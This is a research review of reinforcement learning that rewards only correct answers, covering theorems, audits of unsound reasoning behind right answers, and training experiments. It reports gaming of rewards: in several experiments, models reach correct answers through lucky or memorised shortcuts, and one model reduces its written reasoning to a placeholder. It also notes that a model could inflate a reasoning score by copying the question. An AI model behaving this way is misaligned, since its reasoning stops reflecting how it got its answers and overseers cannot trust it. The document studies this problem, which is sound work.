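Since training on answers depends on the gap between α and β, a developer can improve it by choosing questions on which unsound reasoning fails. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, analyse this for questions with n options. They split the success of unsound reasoning into two parts:

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the chance that flawed reasoning picks the right option for some other reason, such as noticing that the alternatives are implausible. Adding options reduces only the guessing term, while making the wrong options more convincing reduces s.

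Suppose λ is 0.5. If a question has four options and s is 0.6, β is 0.3 + 0.125, or about 0.43. If it has two options but the wrong one is much more tempting, so that s is 0.2, β is 0.1 + 0.25, or 0.35. A two-option question can therefore test reasoning better than a four-option question if its wrong option is tempting enough.

Guo and colleagues trained two models on two-option questions and varied the wrong option. They measured how tempting each wrong option was by counting how often a reference model chose it among its incorrect answers. Qwen2-7B reached 47.0% accuracy when trained with its own most tempting wrong options and 39.9% with the least tempting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 53.2% and 49.4%. Random wrong options did nearly as well as the most tempting ones, so most of the benefit came from avoiding very weak options. These results support the explanation only indirectly,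 because Guo and colleagues measured accuracy and did not report how β changed.

### A task with no direct shortcut

The strongest theorem in favour of outcome rewards concerns a puzzle that a model cannot reliably solve without intermediate steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a model sees the links of two separate paths in a jumbled order, together with a starting point on one of them, and has to name the point where that path ends. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that for a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) of any fixed depth, there are versions of the puzzle that it cannot reliably solve in a single step. A guess between the two endpoints is right half of the time, so β is not zero, but on those versions answering directly is less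 reliable than following the path.

They then prove that a one-layer transformer learns to follow the path link by link when rewarded only for the right endpoint. With enough training, the chance of a correct step gets arbitrarily close to 1, even when the starting point is farther from the end than any in the training data. The model needs a slight initial preference for moving forwards, and some training puzzles must start close to the end.

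Without those easy puzzles, the model's behaviour stays almost the same for a time that grows exponentially with path length. A model that often jumps between the paths is almost equally likely to finish at either end of a long puzzle, so a slightly better step leads to almost the same average reward as a slightly worse one. On short puzzles, a single good step makes a noticeable difference to the reward.

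Even here, a high reward does not determine the method. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a model that mostly moves backwards, occasionally moves forwards, and almost never switches paths. It eventually reaches the right end and earns a nearly perfect reward, but its walk can be made arbitrarily long. Training finds the direct route because of where it starts and how the updates work, not because of the reward alone.

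Their tests on real language models gave similar results. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. Training only on problems at difficulty 15 produced 52.9% accuracy at that difficulty, while training on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 produced 96.2%. A mixture that stopped at 10 still produced 91.6%. In a simpler version of the task, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the dependencies back and then calculated the values in order.

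That is direct evidence that the answers came with orderly reasoning, but it covers only correct solutions and relies on a language model's assessment. The theorem covers a much simpler network than those in use, and it assumes that training follows exact average gradients and adjusts only some of the weights. It also depends on a puzzle designed to need intermediate steps, and many questions in ordinary training sets don't need them.

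### What a correct verdict implies about the steps

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPS, a method that trains a model to judge other models' solutions rather than solve problems itself. The judge reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward only if the verdict is correct. The aim is to produce a good judge of steps without anyone having to label steps.

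They prove a lower bound on how much the judge's written thoughts must contain about which steps are valid:

information about the steps ≥ verification difficulty − outcome error − step–outcome residual

All four quantities are in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has none. The table applies the bound to two sets of solutions. In one, 40% of solutions are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2. In the other, 48% are sound, α is 1 and β is 0, so soundness determines the answer. For simplicity, both cases assume that the judge can tell nothing from a first reading and that only the soundness of the whole solution affects the answer.

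| Term | Meaning | α = 0.9, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification difficulty | Uncertainty about the answer before the judge writes anything | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Outcome error | Uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate, here 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Step–outcome residual | Uncertainty about the answer that would remain if one knew which steps were valid | 0.62 | 0 |
| Least information about the steps | Difficulty minus error and residual | 0.09 | 0.71 |

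The proof first shows that if the judge cannot determine from a first reading whether the answer is right, but its verdicts are usually correct, its written thoughts must supply the missing information. It then shows that if the validity of the steps largely determines whether the answer is right, most of that information must also be about the steps.

False-positive answers weaken the second stage because they increase the residual. When β is 0.2 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the bound guarantees only 0.09 bits. If the judge were wrong 10% of the time, the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing. Shortcuts weaken the first stage. If a judge can recognise wrong answers from their style or from memory, the verification difficulty is low and the written thoughts need not contain much. The bound also concerns information in a technical sense, so it does not guarantee that the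 judge's explicit labels are right. Fan and colleagues warn that a weak model may not turn what it has learned into faithful step-by-step checking.

Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome still produced large gains on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rose from 63.8 to 77.7. A judge with 72 billion parameters, about 18 times as many, scored 78.3 after training on step labels. OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training.

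Training improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its thoughts before its labels, but by only 0.7 points when Fan and colleagues made it output the labels alone. The training also transferred less well to agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over several turns. On these tasks, the average share of cases in which the judge located the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The residual is larger for agent tasks because an agent may fail by never taking a necessary action, even if no single step was wrong.

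Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed a course much like the example with three kinds of chain. It quickly became better at judging outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think it learned to predict that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the same model that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures and then levelled off. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, which requires no step labels.

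For a judge, a correct verdict can be a good surrogate for correct checking. ProcessBench provides more direct evidence of this than accuracy figures alone, because it measures the checking itself. But a model that has learned to find errors in other solutions may not have learned to avoid them in its own.

### The cost of learning from outcomes

Jia and colleagues compare a learner that sees only the total reward for each attempt with one that sees a reward for every step. They prove that when learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, the extra data the first learner needs grows only polynomially with the number of steps, provided that the records cover the situations and actions that the new policy will encounter.

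Their method estimates a reward for each step so that the sums of the estimates match the recorded totals as closely as possible. A learner can then use these estimates as if someone had scored each step. The resulting error grows as the number of steps to the power of 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts.

This works because different attempts often pass through the same situation and then continue differently. A learner could overrate one step, underrate another by the same amount, and still get the total right on one attempt. But if its estimates for the earlier steps were badly wrong, the errors would cancel with some continuations and not with others, so the mistake would show up in the totals.

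The theorem defines the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards, so it does not show that rewarding answers selects sound reasoning. The two kinds of supervision then have the same goal and differ only in how much detail they give. A false-positive answer does not fit this definition. In the attempt at 35 × 35 with two cancelling errors, someone marking the steps would deduct points for both wrong products, while an outcome reward gives full marks. One can still make the theorem fit by setting every step's reward to zero and giving 1 for a correct final answer, but the step rewards then contain no information about validity, and learning them perfectly would not help to distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky one.

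The saving in data may also be small for language models. When a model writes one token at a time, its situation is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that covering every situation then amounts to covering every complete attempt, which can require exponentially more data.

They also leave open what happens when a learner gathers new attempts as it goes, which is how RLVR works. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning from total rewards can still be efficient in that setting, but not always. In one two-step problem, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward, but only with the square of that number if each step is rewarded. Here too, the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, so the result concerns how many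 attempts it takes to reach a goal and does not address the choice of goal.

Jia and colleagues also study process rewards that developers derive from final answers, without anyone checking the steps. One such reward is a step's advantage, which is how much the step raises the chance of an eventual correct answer compared with the average step at that point. They prove that the best policy under this reward is also the best policy under the outcome reward. If developers instead reward the chance of success after each step, the best policy can be different and much worse. The advantage is therefore safer for getting correct answers, but it favors a reliable shortcut just as the outcome reward does. A step with an arithmetic error would earn a positive reward if it made the right final answer more likely.

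## Audits of correct answers: how often the reasoning is unsound

The theorems treat α and β as given, but finding their values for a real model requires reading its reasoning. In an audit, people or other models take answers that a checker has accepted and look for faults in the steps that led to them. Most audits report the unsound share, the percentage of correct answers that came from unsound reasoning.

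### Early audits and the effect of difficulty

In 2022, Google researchers published one of the first figures for how often a language model's correct answers have faulty reasoning. For Minerva, a mathematical model, the share was about 8% on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and it was higher on harder problems.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a much larger count while building *ProcessBench*, the test that Fan and colleagues later used. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solved problems from four collections. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and a label counted only if three agreed.

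| Problems | Correct answers in the sample | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 500 | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of up to five annotators agreed. This probably lowered the rates of unsound reasoning, because annotators could agree that a solution was sound just by saying so, but to agree that it was faulty they also had to name the same step.

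Part of the rise with difficulty would occur even if β were the same on easy and hard questions, because a correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning where sound reasoning is rarer. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the unsound share of correct answers is about 1% when 90% of all responses are sound, but 29% when only 20% are. An auditor who reads only correct answers therefore cannot calculate β, which also depends on how many wrong answers came from unsound reasoning.

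Wang, Yang and colleagues found in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that giving models more attempts at each problem does not eliminate correct answers with unsound reasoning. They let Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models make as many as 256 attempts at a problem, used a reward model to choose one, and had people check its steps. More attempts generally raised accuracy, whether a program marked only the answers or people also checked the reasoning, but the gap between the two accuracies remained. The annotators ignored small slips that did not affect the answer, so the gap was not due to overly strict marking.

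The share of correct answers with unsound reasoning was much higher under pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer. An unsound method that gives the right answer 1% of the time has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts.

Larger models did not always reason more soundly either. On AIME problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained specially in mathematics, had unsound reasoning behind a smaller share of its correct answers than a general Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which skipped more steps. Wang and colleagues did not test models that write long chains of thought, so the rates they found do not describe current reasoning models.

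### Six kinds of false-positive answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with outcome rewards and collected four solutions to each of 170 competition-style problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of typical faults, and four human annotators then checked the solutions and refined the list.

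| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a rule on 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for every number | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the maximum | 18 |
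| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after confused work that does not lead to it | 21 |

One of their problems shows how much luck can be involved. Each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the model has to find where it started.

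Undoing one round takes three moves, but the model counted each move as a whole round. After six moves it had undone only two of the six rounds, and it gave its current position, (−7, −1), as the answer. This is correct because two rounds bring any point back to where it began, so undoing two rounds gives the same result as undoing six. Nothing in the model's reasoning indicates that it used this fact. With five rounds, the same mistake would have led to a wrong answer.

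A second model, which Mang and colleagues trained with a reward for its reasoning, proved that two rounds cancel out and derived the answer properly, but then miscalculated one point while checking its work. That solution also counts as a false positive, although its argument for the answer is sound. The share of correct answers with unsound reasoning can therefore include both lucky guesses and harmless errors.

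Miracle steps are the most suspicious kind of false positive, because the answer seems to come from somewhere other than the written work. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and searched for its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive.

That is far better than chance, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had memorised some answers from its earlier training text, but acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. Having the answer among 64 candidates also doesn't show that the model knew it. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which could reflect a rough estimate as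 easily as a memory. The comparison also leaves out sound solutions, so it does not show whether the model had less access to the correct answer when it reasoned properly.

They then tried four leading models of 2025 on 32 challenge questions, and annotators checked one solution to each question from each model.

| Model | Correct answers | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
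| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates are not typical because Mang and colleagues chose questions on which their small model had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never soundly. Every question could therefore be answered correctly with unsound reasoning. The o4-mini figure may also be too high because that model's very brief solutions made its reasoning hard to judge.

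The small model had learned from outcome rewards, but an audit after training cannot show that the rewards caused its unsound reasoning, because it may have reasoned just as badly before. An audit also cannot predict what more training will do, because it measures the relation between answers and reasoning at only one point in training. In the earlier example with three kinds of chain, the unsound share rose only from 25% to 30% at first but later reached 80%.

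### Models of 2026

Newer models do much better by at least one standard. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic problems. Physicists read most of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

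Of the 154 correct answers, 24 had a false step in the reasoning. In eight of these, the model made the error while exploring an idea or later corrected it. Another seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation errors too small or too remote to change the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

One of those two questions asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that every value except zero occurs exactly twice. The relevant values are distinct, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

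Because Yeadon and colleagues also labelled the wrong answers, their data give an estimate of β:

| Standard for sound reasoning | Unsound among 154 correct answers | Unsound among all 237 solutions | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false step anywhere | 24 (16%) | 107 | 22% |
| A valid argument for the answer | 2 (1%) | 85 | 2% |

β differs about tenfold between the two standards. The looser standard is probably more relevant to a developer who worries that training will reinforce bad methods, because a corrected slip is not a shortcut to the answer.

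Both estimates may be too low for ordinary training questions. Yeadon and colleagues removed multiple-choice and simple recall questions, which are easier to answer correctly by luck. They also did not count a missing justification as an error, so some incomplete arguments may have been counted as sound.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates of a different fault, in which a model replaces the reasoning that a problem was meant to test with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching through numbers. Eleven models answered Olympiad-level and HLE questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of language models judged the solutions. The panel found shortcuts in 8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers, 21% of GPT-5.5's and 44% of those from GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak comparison.

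A shortcut in this sense can be valid. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied sequences of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right. Because their rates measure how often models avoid the intended method, they cannot be used as rates of unsound reasoning.

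They also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline questions they could not solve rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers that used shortcuts. The models mostly declined those questions instead of finding a proper derivation.

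The best models can score well in contests that grade whole proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, in grading that people reviewed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built on open models scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the gold-medal threshold.

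*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes stricter grading of the same six problems. A complete proof earned 7 points, and a proof missing any essential step earned none. Another frontier model checked each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the checks. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs.

The old rates for small open models do not describe these systems. But a model that can write a complete proof may still reason incompletely when only the answer counts. GPT-5.5 earned a nearly perfect score in the proof contest, yet Ren and colleagues' panel found shortcuts in a fifth of its correct answers to other hard questions.

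### How judge error changes the rates

Reading solutions is slow, so many auditors use a language model as the judge. If the true unsound share is r, the share that the judge reports is

reported share = r × (chance of catching an unsound solution) + (1 − r) × (chance of flagging a sound one).

False alarms matter most when unsound reasoning is rare, because there are more sound solutions to flag by mistake. Mang and colleagues' data show this clearly. Their annotators and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 859 correct answers from the two small models:

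| Problems | Correct answers | Unsound according to people | Unsound according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |
| All four collections | 859 | 35% | 45% |

Gemini missed only nine of the 304 solutions that people considered unsound, but it flagged 93 of the 555 that they accepted. On MATH, these extra flags doubled the measured rate of unsound reasoning. The 98% precision that Mang and colleagues report for Gemini applies to the solutions it passed as sound. People agreed with 76% of its flags.

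Ren and colleagues' panel made both kinds of error more often, missing 39% of the shortcuts and flagging 17% of the clean solutions in a sample labelled by experts. They conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, because misses outnumbered false alarms, but they had deliberately included many suspicious solutions in that sample. With these error rates, the panel would underestimate the share of solutions with shortcuts only if the true share were above about 30%, and would overestimate it below that.

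The same error rates cannot hold for every model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported share of 8% is lower than false alarms alone would produce. If they did hold, GPT-5.5's reported 21% would correspond to a true share of about 9%, and GPT-4.1's 44% to about 61%. The ranking of strong and weak models is probably more reliable than the individual percentages.

A correct answer can also make a judge too lenient. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) spoiled the reasoning in solutions to mathematics problems but kept the answers correct, for example by deleting an essential step or shuffling the order of the steps. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, accepted between 17% and 48% of the spoiled solutions as flawless, although they could solve nearly all the problems themselves. People recruited online, who were given an easier selection of problems, graded 74.5%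 of spoiled solutions correctly.

In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the solver must find the number of trucks. The spoiled solution gives the answer as 20, citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and showing no calculation. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. Sun and colleagues found that models often solve the problem first and then check whether the answers match, which does not catch wrong steps when the answer is right.

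Planted flaws may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, but errors that a model made by itself provide similar evidence. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of faulty solutions with wrong final answers and 83% of those with right ones. An auditor who measures a judge's error rates on a mixture of right and wrong answers will therefore overestimate how well the judge catches unsound reasoning behind right answers.

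Human labels also have limits. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, human and model reviewers agreed on whether the answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions that both had labelled, but on whether the reasoning contained an error for only 79.3%. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases in which a correct answer had a false step. With only 24 cases, a few different decisions would noticeably change the 16% rate.

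### Sound reasoning marked wrong

The opposite error occurs when a model reasons soundly and the checker rejects its answer. Among the 99 HLE physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Faulty answer keys seem to have been a bigger problem on these questions than lucky answers.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists investigate 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program marked a rope tension of P/(3√6) wrong because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions where GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. That selection favours faulty questions, so these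 proportions do not apply to all wrong answers.

Even specialists make mistakes in their solutions to new problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, gave the right final answer to 49. Several of its other answers initially seemed wrong, but when Chandra and colleagues consulted the physicists, they found subtle mistakes in the physicists' own solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected one in every case.

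Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so the score is not direct evidence of sound reasoning. However, they asked for numbers that are hard to guess, which makes lucky answers unlikely. A mistake in a reference solution is also easiest to notice when the model's answer differs from it. If a model made the same mistake as the expert, both would appear to be right.

Ansari and colleagues warn that training on flawed questions could penalise correct reasoning and reinforce errors. A question has no effect on training if no attempt matches its faulty answer key. But if an unsound attempt happens to match the key, β is higher than α on that question, so training favours the unsound reasoning.

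## Training experiments: what rewarding answers does to reasoning

Researchers can't tell from a single audit whether training on answers improved or damaged a model's reasoning. They have to measure the reasoning before and after training, or at several points during it. Results from studies that did this seem to conflict, partly because the studies did not all measure the same property.

### More sound reasoning on hard mathematics

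Wen and colleagues, who were trying to settle a dispute, report the most favourable results. Earlier researchers had compared models trained by rewarding correct answers with their base models, using pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts gives the correct answer. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them with many attempts. Some researchers concluded that the base model could already produce every correct line of reasoning, and that training only helped it produce one in fewer attempts.

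Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were lucky. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the K attempts has both a correct answer and a sound chain of thought. Of the eight attempts at 35 × 35, three had the correct answer, and two of those also had sound reasoning. Two attempts drawn at random from the eight have a 64% chance of including a correct answer, but only a 46% chance of including a correct answer with sound reasoning.

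One experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from it by rewarding correct answers to math problems. Each model made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each chain of thought three times.

The base model caught up on the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025 under pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which the base model cannot have memorised because they appeared after its training text ended. Training made less difference on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 because the base model could already find sound solutions within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, whereas the training problems were all mathematical,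 with whole-number answers.

One of the base model's lucky solutions concerned a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The problem asks for the largest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD for every such rhombus. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, then misplaced a corner. A square on that curve would have BD² = 960, but the second mistake halved this to 480, the correct answer.

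The judge was a small model, and Wen and colleagues checked only some of its verdicts by hand. But a lenient judge would probably have narrowed the gap between the trained and base models at 1,024 attempts, because a single wrongly accepted chain is enough to count as a success and the base model had more failures that could be wrongly accepted. The trained model also scored well under the strictest rule, which required a chain to pass all three checks.

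Wen and colleagues then repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. That share rose from the first steps and kept rising, on both easy and hard training questions. Performance on AIME 2024 also improved within the first 20 steps, so the better reasoning carried over to new problems.

Accuracy and the share of correct answers with sound reasoning both rose, so the share of all responses that were both sound and correct, pα, must have risen too. These measures count soundness only among correct answers, so they do not show how much of the gain came from more sound reasoning and how much from fewer final slips after sound reasoning.

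The results on easy training questions are less encouraging. After 180 steps, accuracy on most of them was close to 100%, yet a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. On such questions, unsound reasoning must nearly always lead to the right answer, so β is close to 1, although Wen and colleagues had expected training to lower it. Once every attempt in a group is correct, GRPO has no contrast to learn from, so more training on the same question doesn't repair the reasoning. Some of the flaws may have been false alarms, since the judge was also instructed to look for missing steps.

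### Answers that depend less on the reasoning

Yu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with the two tests introduced earlier, in which they cut the chain of thought short or had a second model follow its steps. They used the cuts to score the causal importance of reasoning. They cut the chain after each token and compared the model's probability of giving its original answer with the probability after the full chain, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The score is the average divergence over all the cuts, and a low score means that the answer depends little on the chain.

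The other score, sufficiency of reasoning, is the share of chains that led the second model, GPT-4o-mini, to the same answer with and without the question.

In one study, researchers chose 40 tasks that the starting model could sometimes do from ReasoningGym, a library of automatically generated puzzles that includes ciphers, geometry, number puzzles and matrix manipulation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 20,000 examples of each task, rewarding correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a puzzle similar to sudoku, ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, which was the placeholder text from its instructions.

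Yu and colleagues suspected that the models could do many of these tasks without written reasoning, so they also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out reasoning were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. So the low scores on the first group of tasks are correct. Written reasoning was of little use to the models there, and they were not rewarded for keeping it informative.

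On the hardest level of the MATH collection, the same kind of training had the opposite effect. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Across the 40 puzzles, the two measures rose reliably only when accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The gain of 45 points on MATH was slightly smaller, but it fits the broader tendency of the measures to improve when accuracy rises a lot. The MATH result also brings Yu and colleagues' findings closer to those of Wen and colleagues, whose best results also came from hard mathematics.

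### Different true endpoints

Neither causal importance nor sufficiency measures whether the steps are valid. Three possible responses to 35 × 35 that all end in 1225 show how the properties can come apart:

| Reasoning | Valid and complete? | Causal importance | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "35 × 30 = 1040, 35 × 5 = 185", which the model adds to get its answer | No | High | Yes |
| "35 × 30 = 1050, 35 × 5 = 175", from a model that already had the answer | Yes | Near zero | Yes |
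| "Multiply by the tens and the units, then add", from a model that already had the answer | No | Near zero | No |

Wen and colleagues' findings on validity and Yu and colleagues' findings on dependence can therefore both be right. A correct answer may be a good surrogate for one endpoint and a poor surrogate for the other, just as blood pressure predicts a drug's effect on strokes much better than its effect on heart failure.

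The two teams also used different models and tasks. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the family of tasks the same and varied the size of the model. Each problem described ten yes-or-no variables, the links between them and all the relevant probabilities. The model had to work out how likely one variable was, for example after another had been forced to take a certain value. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and used o4-mini to check 80 solutions to each type of question for errors before and after training.

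In models that were competent enough at the start, training reduced calculation errors and errors in derivation, such as ignoring a link between two variables or failing to distinguish forcing a value from observing it. The smallest model, by contrast, tried to work through the probabilities before training but rarely succeeded, and after training it gave the answer without working through them.

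Answer rewards could produce both results. They reinforce written reasoning when it reaches the correct answer more reliably than a direct guess. But a guess may be just as reliable for a model that almost always makes a mistake in a long derivation. Yu and colleagues saw a similar difference between model sizes. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while sufficiency generally improved for their 7-billion-parameter model.

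Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, took 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B saved during training and planted arithmetic errors in its solutions to grade-school problems. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the errors from the model's internal activity rather than its text. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probe did no better on later versions than on earlier ones. Its score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

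This suggests that training did not improve the model's internal recognition of errors, but it does not show whether the model made fewer of them. The gain in accuracy was small, and the earliest version had already been trained for 200 steps. Wen and colleagues saw their model improve well before 200 steps, so Bangera and Gupta could have missed an early change.

### Two ways to keep the reasoning useful

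Yu and colleagues tried to reverse the decline on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They first trained the model to imitate a few worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and then rewarded correct answers as before. The approximate results at the end were:

| Worked solutions per task | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
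| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from a plateau of about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Rewarding answers alone had therefore left the model with a worse method than it could have learned, probably because the better method was too rare at the start for training to reinforce. But the worked solutions came from a stronger model and showed how to do the tasks, so some of the gain may reflect new knowledge of the tasks rather than better reasoning habits.

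Their other remedy, which needs no worked solutions, was to add the causal importance or the sufficiency of each response to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one of the measures generally improved both, and final accuracy was about the same as with the answer reward alone. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when they removed any restatement of the question before scoring. The added reward did not reliably help on tasks that the model almost never got right, because it gave no information about how to solve them.

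### Questions that training does not fix

A model can keep receiving rewards on a question and still not learn to answer it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, call a question unlearnable if the model answers it correctly in less than 10% of attempts before training, produces at least one correct answer during training, and still succeeds in less than 10% of attempts at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they counted only questions that met these criteria in three separate runs. Of the questions that were hard at the start, 30.2% were unlearnable for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 21.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and 16.7% for Qwen2.5-3B.

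GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5. Before training, the reasoning was considerably worse on unlearnable questions than on hard questions that the model later learned. The gap widened during training because the reasoning improved on the learnable questions but stayed poor on many of the unlearnable ones.

One of these questions asks for the volume of a three-dimensional region. The model described the region as a square, gave it corners with negative coordinates, which the question ruled out, and calculated its area as 256. It then multiplied by 1/8 without explanation to get 32, the correct volume.

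More rewards did not help the model catch up on the unlearnable questions. Chen and colleagues made sure that every group of eight attempts contained exactly one correct answer, reusing earlier ones when necessary, but these questions still lagged behind. Relaxing the limits on how far the model could change in one step did not help either, nor did training on correct solutions from another model. They also calculated how each question's correct answers would change the model's weights. For unlearnable questions, these changes had little in common with the changes from other questions, so progress on other questions did not carry over.

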